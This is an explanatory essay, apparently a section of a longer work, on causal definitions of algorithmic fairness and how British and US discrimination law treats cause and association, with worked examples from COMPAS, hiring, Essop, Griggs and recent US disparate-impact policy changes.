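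| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates in the last two rows. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, formerly called Northpointe, replied that the ratings were calibrated. To check this, let p be the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of reoffenders rated medium or high risk, and f the same share among the others. Of the people rated medium or high risk, the proportion who reoffend is

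t · p / [t · p + f · (1 − p)].

This gives about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which are fairly close. If Equivant had equalised the error rates by making t 65% and f 35% in both groups, the proportions would have been 67% and 54%, so the same rating would have meant quite different risks. Apart from special cases such as a perfect predictor, a tool cannot meet both criteria when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

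Chiappa and Isaac think the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is irrelevant because neither criterion fits the case. A record of reoffending usually depends on an arrest, and police concentrate patrols in certain neighbourhoods, often ones with many non-white and low-income residents. Race can therefore affect the recorded outcome through neighbourhood and prior arrests. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 40% and 30%. A tool that predicted these records perfectly would have equal error rates and perfect calibration, but it would rate a larger share of the heavily policed group as dangerous.

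This argument shows that a tool can meet either criterion and still be unfair. But unequal error rates can also cause harm. A defendant who would not have reoffended may lose their liberty because of a high score, and this happened more often to Black defendants.

### Constraining only the impermissible paths

A criterion based on the unfair-path view has to treat the paths separately. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) define causal statistical parity as the condition that the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the attribute on the prediction are all zero. This is stricter than requiring equal selection rates, which can occur when nonzero effects cancel out. They relax the condition by letting a court or regulator list permitted paths, which they call the business-necessity set after a concept in employment law, and requiring zero effects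 only along the other paths.

The effect along a permitted path must be the same for the prediction as for the recorded outcome. If we permit the path through education in the hiring example but not the penalty, the predictions should have a direct part of zero and a spurious part of −0.208. An algorithm that weighted education so heavily that the spurious part grew to −0.4 would fail, even though education is a permitted ground. The requirement leads to equal selection rates when no path is permitted and to calibration when every path is permitted. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore see the two criteria as ends of a range. The criteria still conflict mathematically, but one can settle the conflict by deciding which paths to permit.

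Plečko and Bareinboim apply this to COMPAS by imagining a court that permits only differences due to age and sex, which they treat as common causes. The table gives the gap between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with signs set so that the parts add up. The adjusted predictions come from a model they trained after removing the direct and indirect effects of race from the data.

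| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending | −0.1 | +5.1 | +3.2 | +8.2 |
| COMPAS predictions | +6.0 | +7.7 | +3.8 | +17.5 |
| Adjusted predictions | −0.7 | +0.2 | +2.8 | +2.3 |

The gap in the COMPAS predictions is about twice the gap in recorded reoffending. Much of the increase is a direct effect of race (6.0 points, with a margin of 3.0), although race has almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that COMPAS treats defendants differently by race. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because COMPAS starts from a 137-point assessment and the dataset contains only age, sex, offence history and the current charge. The estimated direct effect therefore includes any effect of race that passes through assessment answers missing from the dataset.

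The rule for permitted paths has the same weakness as calibration. If the court had permitted the indirect path, the predictions would have had to reproduce the 5.1 points in the record, including any part that came from uneven policing.

### Applicant profiles written by language models

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) extends this approach to text in which a language model makes up several related facts. In the paper's example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst supplies each person's age and sex, and the model writes a story that includes their education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that arise through education. Equalising average salaries between the sexes would remove those differences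 too.

The system first estimates from survey data how the attributes depend on one another. It then alters the data to remove the unwanted effects, draws one person's details from the altered data, and puts them in the prompt. The language model writes a story around those details. Permitting education exempts from removal every causal path through it, such as sex → education → employment → salary, but not sex → employment → salary. A user can also ask the system to fill in a person's sex from the other details. With all effects removed, the answer depends only on background variables such as age, so a high salary no longer makes the answer "man" more likely.

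Okanović and colleagues tested the system with four language models on three US surveys and an artificial population. When they removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects together, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they permitted the path through education, part of the salary gap remained, as intended.

The four models' similar results are not very surprising, since the system fixes the main facts before the model writes anything. We learn less from the experiments about the rest of the story, such as how the model describes a person's character, and Okanović and colleagues warn that stereotypes may remain. Their method removes or keeps all the background variables together, so an analyst cannot permit differences due to age while removing differences due to region.

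### The objection from welfare

Even if we agree on which paths are unfair, forcing decisions to satisfy a causal criterion may have bad results. Nilforoshan and colleagues study a college that knows each applicant's race and test score, x, and can admit only a fixed share of applicants. Each decision-maker values an admission by

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0),

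where the target group is one that the college wants to admit more often. The weight λ is zero or more and expresses how much the decision-maker values diversity. Decision-makers can differ in λ, but they rank applicants within each group in the same way. The best policy for any of them sets a threshold for each group and admits everyone above it.

A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision-maker prefers some other policy that the college could afford. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. Path-specific fairness requires that changing race along chosen paths would not change admission rates, and counterfactual fairness is the special case that covers all causal paths. The theorem also applies to two definitions based on equal admission rates among applicants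 with the same potential to graduate. Exceptions are possible, but a distribution chosen at random would practically never be one. The theorem assumes that applicants' values of u are spread out continuously, so that no large group has exactly the same value.

For counterfactual fairness in this example, the result is more extreme, because the college has to admit people by lottery. Suppose that, of the high scorers in one group, 90% would still have scored high in the other group and 10% would have scored low. Their admission rate must then equal

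0.9 × (rate for the other group's high scorers) + 0.1 × (rate for the other group's low scorers).

If the college admits all of these high scorers, the sum must be 1, so it must admit everyone in the other group. By the same argument in reverse, it must also admit the low scorers in the first group. The same reasoning applies to whichever type of applicant has the highest admission rate, so every applicant must have the same chance of admission.

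In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that for each causal definition they tested, some unconstrained policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. The theorem concerns the preferences of decision-makers, so it does not show that the constraints leave every group worse off. An applicant with a low score, for example, gains from a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues say only that the constraints may harm the groups they are meant to protect. The theorem also does not apply to anyone who objects to judging applicants by race regardless of the results, since the preferred policies generally use different thresholds for different races.

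The lottery result has an exception when race changes everyone's score by the same amount. If belonging to one group lowered every member's score by 10 points, the college could set that group's threshold 10 points lower and satisfy counterfactual fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. Silva observes that no experiment can distinguish some models with a uniform effect from models in which the effect varies randomly between people. So an untestable assumption can determine whether counterfactual fairness permits sensible thresholds or only a lottery.

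Silva's defence of counterfactual fairness, written in response to other critics, suggests two further replies. The first is that the criterion applies to predictions, not decisions. A college could make a counterfactually fair prediction for each applicant and then pursue other aims in its decisions, such as a minimum intake from a disadvantaged background. This avoids the theorem because the decisions no longer have to satisfy the constraint, so the college would still have to justify any effect of race that it adds when making them.

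The other reply concerns what the college is trying to maximise. Suppose two applicants both scored 70, and the first has a disability that lowers scores by 10 points. The first would have scored 80 without the disability, and the second would have scored 60 with it. Averaging each applicant's two potential scores gives 75 and 65, so a prediction based on these averages reflects the first applicant's greater ability. Silva accepts that this applicant may face the same obstacles at college and have a lower chance of graduating. But Silva argues that institutions should not treat this as inevitable and could share the consequences of failure, for instance by making it easy to transfer to a more suitable programme. The decision-makers in the theorem, by contrast, take graduation rates as given.

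Jørgensen and colleagues also worry about constraints, but they propose changing the goal instead. They ask which features an employer could legitimately use even if they were correlated with the attribute, such as the quality of an applicant's work. They call a utility function fair if, once the employer knows those features, learning the attribute would not help raise expected utility. If the attribute is parental leave, an employer who values total hours worked fails this test. The employer would pass by counting only how far a person's hours differ from the average among people with the same leave status, and could then choose the best policy without a further constraint. Nilforoshan and colleagues also recommend putting preferences such as diversity into the utility function. Someone still has to decide which features are legitimate, and that judgement is much like deciding which paths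 are legitimate.

The welfare objection also applies to non-causal criteria. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equal error rates, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz showing that fairness criteria can harm marginalised groups if they are based on wrong assumptions about benefits and harms. It also discusses the "levelling down" objection to parity, that one can achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off. One alternative is to minimise the harm to whichever group has the highest error rate.

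Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that enforcing causal fairness almost always reduces accuracy, and they measure the loss path by path. For each path, they divide the reduction in the group gap by the accuracy lost from blocking the path, so a designer can see where a constraint narrows the gap most for the accuracy lost. But they measure accuracy against the recorded outcome, so the loss is not always a real drawback. In the hiring example, removing the 0.1 penalty from predictions for believers, who are 40% of applicants, raises the mean squared error by 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004, but only because the predictions no longer reproduce the employer's discrimination.

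## How discrimination law treats cause and association

Legislatures have settled part of the argument about which paths are unfair by passing statutes. British and US law both recognise two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts one group at a disadvantage and has no adequate justification.

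In a direct discrimination claim, the attribute must have caused the treatment. An indirect claim instead requires that the rule caused the group's disadvantage, and the attribute need not have caused anything.

### Whether the attribute caused the treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers to act against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied a but-for test to these words, under which a fact is a cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. A decision can have several such causes, so an employer who dismisses a woman partly for lateness is still liable if a man who was late as often would have kept his job. Since 1991, a claimant can also win limited remedies by showing that a protected attribute was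 one of the employer's motives, even if the decision would have been the same without it.

The question in *Bostock* was whether an employer who dismisses someone for being gay or transgender does so because of sex. The majority imagined a man and a woman who are alike in every relevant way, both attracted to men. If the employer dismisses only the man, his sex made the difference. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, added a man and a woman who are both attracted to women. Alito argued that an employer who dismisses the two gay employees and keeps the other two is responding to sexual orientation and not to sex.

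The disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Let A be a person's sex, G the sex they are attracted to, and S whether the two match. The employer dismisses people because of S:

A → S ← G, S → Y.

If we change A and hold G fixed, S changes and so does the outcome. If we hold S fixed instead, nothing happens to the outcome. The majority therefore found disparate treatment in an effect of sex that passes entirely through another variable. (Constructivists about race and sex have a deeper doubt, about whether we can change the attribute alone at all.)

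A but-for test also applies to one person at a time, which limits what group figures can prove. In the second version of the hiring example, the employer hires 22.5% of believers and would have hired 32.5% without the penalty for belief. If the penalty never helps anyone, about 13% of rejected believers (10 of every 77.5) lost the job because of their belief, and 25% of those who were highly educated did. A civil claimant normally has to show that discrimination was more likely than not, so even conclusive proof of the penalty would not by itself win an individual's case. In US claims about a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, once the claimants prove the pattern, the employer has to show that it rejected a particular person for some other reason.

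### A skills test with unexplained results

In Britain, under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates indirectly when it applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everybody that puts people who share an attribute at a particular disadvantage. The claimant must also suffer that disadvantage, and the employer must be unable to show that the provision, criterion or practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Supreme Court considered which causal links this definition requires in two appeals decided together in 2017. Lady Hale wrote the judgment for a unanimous court, and Employment Cases Update reproduces it in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*.

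The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment, which was the same for every job, before promoting them to certain grades. In 2010, a firm of occupational psychologists found that the pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and that the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger candidates. Chance would produce differences this large about once in a thousand times. Nobody could explain the differences. Mr Essop, an immigration officer, led a group of 49 people who had failed.

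The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why the pass rates differed. Otherwise, it said, nobody could tell whether an individual had suffered the same disadvantage as the group, and people who failed for unrelated reasons could benefit from other people's claims. The employment judge agreed, the appeal tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office.

The Supreme Court held that claimants need not prove why a requirement puts their group at a disadvantage. No British or European definition of indirect discrimination since 1975 had expressly required them to. Lady Hale gave the example of chess, in which women have on average achieved lower grades than men. Nobody agrees on why, but requiring a high chess grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage. In *Essop*, the disadvantage was failing the test. Members of the group failed it disproportionately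 often, and each claimant had failed it.

Claimants still have to show that the rule caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves. A candidate who did not prepare, or who went to the wrong place, was not harmed by the requirement, and the employer may defeat the claim by showing this. The court sent the claims back to the tribunal without finding that the Home Office had discriminated, and the Home Office could also try to justify the test there.

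Lady Hale wrote that a correlation is not the same as a causal link, but also that claimants commonly use statistics to prove a group's disadvantage. These statements are compatible because they concern different links. Race and test results may be associated through any kind of path, causal or not, but the requirement to pass the test causes people who fail it to lose a chance of promotion.

We can write this with a variable R for the rule, where R = 1 if the employer applies it and R = 0 if not. The rule's effect on the group difference is

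[P(Y=1|A=1, do(R=1)) − P(Y=1|A=0, do(R=1))] − [P(Y=1|A=1, do(R=0)) − P(Y=1|A=0, do(R=0))].

We intervene on the rule and only condition on the attribute. Each bracketed term is therefore an ordinary group difference, which includes association through back-door paths.

In the first version of the hiring example, the gap is −0.208. If the employer still hired 45% of applicants but ignored education, the gap would be zero. The employer's use of education therefore causes the whole gap, even though belief has no effect on hiring. On the reasoning in *Essop*, believers could bring a claim and the employer would have to justify its use of education, so a back-door path can be enough to require a justification in British law.

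### A pay scale for prison chaplains

Mr Naeem, the claimant in the other appeal, was an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. Until 2002, the Prison Service hired Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaries. Mr Naeem became a salaried employee in 2004. Pay rose with each year of service, and at that time a chaplain needed 17 years to reach the top of the scale. In April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. A Christian and a Muslim who had started on the same day and received the same appraisals would have earned the same, so the pay scale did not treat anyone worse because of religion.

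Unlike in *Essop*, everyone knew the reason for the gap. Muslim chaplains had started later because the Prison Service had not needed them earlier, but the Court of Appeal thought this was the wrong kind of reason because it did not reflect anything peculiar to them as Muslims. Lady Hale replied that one could say the same about almost any reason. Nothing about being a woman requires someone to take the larger share of childcare, yet courts had already accepted that rewarding length of service can disadvantage women because they tend to do so. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Essop and others (Appellants) v Home Office (UK Border Agency) (Respondent)* (2017), the reason for the disadvantage may be lawful in itself and outside the employer's control.

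The appeal tribunal had also narrowed the comparison to chaplains employed since 2002, among whom it found no disadvantage. The Supreme Court instead compared everyone on the pay scale. Looking only at recent starters holds the starting date roughly fixed, and the starting date is what connects religion to pay. The narrower comparison therefore hides the disparity the claimant is complaining about, as adjusting for too much does in a regression.

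Mr Naeem won both of these arguments but lost the case because the original employment tribunal had found the pay scale justified. The Prison Service was moving towards a six-year scale, which the tribunal thought was long enough for a chaplain to gain the necessary experience. By 2009 the scale had been shortened to nine years for new chaplains, but a government pay freeze then interrupted the change. The tribunal accepted that the remaining disadvantage was no more than an orderly transition required. The appeal tribunal had suggested quicker remedies, such as backdating Mr Naeem's length of service. Lady Hale agreed that a tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that someone has suggested. But whether they would have worked was a question of fact, and an appeal court can correct only errors of law.

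### Griggs and the search for a specific practice

US disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required applicants for certain jobs to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

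A gap in a workforce is not enough to prove disparate impact. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact from that contrast and required the workers to identify the practice that had caused it. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and reversed the part of *Wards Cove* that made claimants disprove the employer's justification. Claimants must still identify a specific practice, but they may treat a decision process as one practice if they can show that its elements are inseparable.

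A disparate-impact claim under Title VII now has three stages. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets them out in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

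Courts therefore consider business necessity after causation, as a reason for tolerating an effect that the claimant has already proved. Business necessity resembles the list of permitted paths in Plečko and Bareinboim's criterion, but courts judge only the employer's practice, not the whole path. In the hiring example, the employer has to justify relying on education but does not have to explain why believers have less of it.

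The last stage concerns how the employer uses education. If the employer hired 60% of highly educated applicants and 30% of the others, instead of 70% and 20%, it would still hire 45% overall, but the gap would shrink from −0.208 to −0.125. Whether that is a real alternative depends on how much worse, if at all, the people hired would do the job.

Overall hiring rates can also hide a practice that needs justifying. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but we can apply the same arithmetic to belief. In the version of the example where believers have more education and the employer penalises them by 15 points, it hires 42.5% of believers and 36.7% of non-believers. The lower rate is 86% of the higher,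 so the employer passes this check even though it discriminates against every believer.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written test at 68% of the rate for white candidates, but the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates was no defence against a claim by those the test had excluded.

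### What "robust causality" requires

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended disparate-impact liability to the Fair Housing Act. The claimant argued that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court also imposed a "robust causality" requirement, so that defendants are not liable for racial disparities they did not create.

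The requirement that a rule cause a disparity can be read in two ways. On one reading, it is enough that the rule turns an existing difference between groups into a difference in outcomes, as the Home Office test did. On the other, the defendant must also be responsible for the existing difference.

Appeals courts have divided on the point. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove legal immigration status, a rule that threatened far more Latino tenants than others. The trial judge thought the tenants' immigration status, not the rule, caused the disparity. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. But in 2019 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim against Dallas-area landlords who refused housing vouchers, which were held mostly by Black people. It did so partly because the claimant had not alleged facts that made the landlords responsible for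 where Black people lived.

The Office of Legal Counsel wants claimants to show that the practice itself, "not external factors", caused the impact. If this requirement only excludes disparities that would exist without the practice, it fits the formula above. If it excludes every case in which an outside factor contributes, almost no claim could succeed. North Carolina's segregated schools, which Duke Power did not run, were part of the reason the company's diploma requirement excluded so many Black applicants. Lady Hale's answer to the Court of Appeal in Mr Naeem's case also applies here.

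### Regressions that leave something out

A claimant who uses a regression to prove disparate treatment faces the objection that the regression omits a variable. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service used regressions to compare salaries after adjusting for education, length of service and job title. Black employees earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974, and $395 less in 1975. The Court of Appeals refused to accept the regressions as evidence of discrimination because they left out other influences on pay, including differences between counties.

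The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. A regression can help to prove discrimination without including every measurable variable. Leaving one out normally affects how much weight the regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions may be so incomplete that they are irrelevant. The employer in *Bazemore* had only listed missing factors, without trying to show that the disparity would disappear if the analysis included them.

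This treats an omission much as a sensitivity analysis does. Suppose working in a richer county added $1,000 to a salary. That would account for the whole $331 only if the share of white employees in richer counties were 33 percentage points higher than the share of comparable Black employees, which the employer could check in its own records. With job title, the concern is including it rather than omitting it, because adjusting for it would hide discrimination in who got the better-paid titles.

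### Why the causal and legal categories do not match

People who apply causal models to discrimination often equate the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact. This works in simple cases, but not in general:

| Practice | Causal part of the gap | Likely legal category |
|---|---|---|
| An employer marks believers down for their belief | Direct | Direct discrimination |
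| A swimming pool gives free entry at state pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men | Indirect | Direct discrimination |
| An employer prefers people whom its mostly non-believing staff refer | Indirect | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |
| An employer selects on education, which also influences belief | Spurious | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |
| A lender avoids certain areas in order to avoid Black borrowers | Indirect or spurious | Direct discrimination |

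In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay to use the swimming pool. Sex affected the price through pension age, but because pension age corresponded exactly with sex, the House of Lords treated it as a proxy for sex and found direct discrimination. Lady Hale noted in *Essop* that if every minority candidate had failed the test, the case would have been closer to direct discrimination for the same reason. A British claimant might try the same argument in Zhang and Bareinboim's extreme version of the hiring example, where education coincides exactly with belief. However, that match arises only from who happened to apply, whereas the law tied pension age to sex.

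US courts can find intentional discrimination in a rule that never mentions race if the decision-maker chose the rule for its racial effects. If a lender refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods, a causal graph with race, neighbourhood and loan approval looks the same whether the lender chose those neighbourhoods for the racial effects or because of unpaid loans.

A disparate-impact claim needs more than an indirect effect. Most of Berkeley's admissions gap ran through women's choice of department, so a claimant would have to point to something the university did, such as giving fewer places to the departments women preferred. The estimated direct effect is imperfect evidence of disparate treatment because it depends on which variables the records contain.

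### What the US executive has changed since 2025

In Executive Order 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability and, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect in each area has depended on the source of liability.

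| Law | Area | Source of disparate-impact liability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI | Programmes with federal funding | Agency regulations | Several agencies have removed it |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending | Mainly a regulation and official guidance | The regulator has removed it, and courts may disagree |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing | The Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the statute | The 2015 decision still binds lower courts |
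| Title VII | Employment | *Griggs*, and the statute since 1991 | Private claims continue |

Title VI of the 1964 Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that the statute itself covers only intentional discrimination and that private parties cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, so only agencies could enforce them. The Department of Justice (2025) therefore ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI for the bodies it funds when it deleted the relevant provisions from its own regulations on 10 December. The law firm Pillsbury's note *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* says the provisions had stood for over 50 years and the department removed them without public consultation. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published a similar rule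 in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same change for schools in July.

In lending, the consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2026), published a rule on 22 April, effective from 21 July, that removed the "effects test" from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that this ends an enforcement programme that once included work against redlining. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Mortgage lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

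Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has read that language unconstitutionally, and proposes a narrower reading. It does not call for courts to strike the language down. Executive agencies customarily follow the Office's opinions, but courts do not have to, and AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers that private claims remain available. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a law blog post, notes that the same rules cover religion, although claimants seldom use them in religion cases.

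Other agencies continued to withdraw from disparate-impact enforcement during the summer and autumn. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC revoked its guidance on criminal records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). It had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These steps make a federal investigation less likely and leave employers with less official advice, but an employee can still sue.

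### Whether a disparity should count only as evidence of intent

The Office of Legal Counsel wants disparate impact to be a way of detecting intentional discrimination. On its reading, a disparity creates liability only when the circumstances suggest that the employer probably meant to discriminate. The employer only has to show that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and the claimant has to prove that an alternative would work equally well.

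The main argument for this is constitutional. If employers are liable for disparities they did not intend, they have a reason to monitor and adjust the racial make-up of their workforce, and the Constitution does not let the government push them into treating people differently by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, since it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office further objects to the burden of defending ordinary hiring criteria. The 1978 guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items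 for documenting that a test is valid, depending on the method.

The argument against the Office's position starts with the text of Title VII, which refers to a practice that "causes a disparate impact" and does not mention intent at that point. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The Office replies that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true, but the Court did not base its decision on it. The Office also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job, although *Griggs* struck down requirements of both kinds.

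The 1991 Act causes further trouble for the narrow reading. One of its stated purposes was to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also ties the meaning of an alternative practice to the law on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Yet the Office cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, with costs taken into account. (Four justices had proposed this a year earlier, so the point is arguable.)

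The Office says that virtually every employment practice has an adverse impact on some group. If so, a disparity is weak evidence of intent. Suppose one employer in ten penalises believers, and 90% of those employers have a large gap, as do half of the others. Then only one in six employers with a large gap penalises believers. The Office recognises this, which is why its test depends so much on whether the practice has any plausible purpose. But a practice can have a plausible purpose, exclude many people and still be useless for predicting who will do the job well.

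Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI screening systems can reject qualified applicants without anyone intending it, for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A test of intent is of little use in such a case, but disparate-impact law lets the applicant ask whether the system measures anything the job requires. Lady Hale made the related point in *Essop* that there is no shame in an employer having to justify a rule, because a claim of indirect discrimination does not accuse anyone of hostility.

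The constitutional worry is strongest where employers would find it cheaper to balance their workforce than to defend their criteria, and weaker where they can easily show that a criterion works. This supports a manageable standard of proof for business necessity. It is a weaker reason to excuse a criterion that does not work just because nobody meant harm.

### Intent without a disparity

A pending Supreme Court case raises the reverse question. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted new criteria for admission to its most competitive middle schools, and these criteria do not mention race. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, Somin (2026) believes that the county probably meant to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. In ruling for the county, the lower courts considered that Asian Americans made up a larger share of those admitted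 than of applicants. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a claimant must show a disparate impact measured against the group's share of applicants.

Suppose a group makes up 300 of 1,000 applicants for 100 places, and it won 50 places under the old policy but wins 35 under the new one. Its admission rate has fallen from 16.7% to 11.7%, which is still higher than the 9.3% rate for everyone else under the new policy. The group is doing well relative to the applicant pool, even though it has lost 15 places because of the change. The gap between the two current rates is a group difference, while the loss of 15 places is an effect of the policy. If the claim is that the county changed the policy in order to harm the group, the relevant comparison is with the old policy.

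The Court's answer could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. The civil rights organisation PRRAC (2026) supports the county's policy and fears a broader ruling against race-neutral efforts to increase diversity. But it notes that the question before the Court is narrow, and that a lower court could still uphold the policy even if the Court rules for the claimant.
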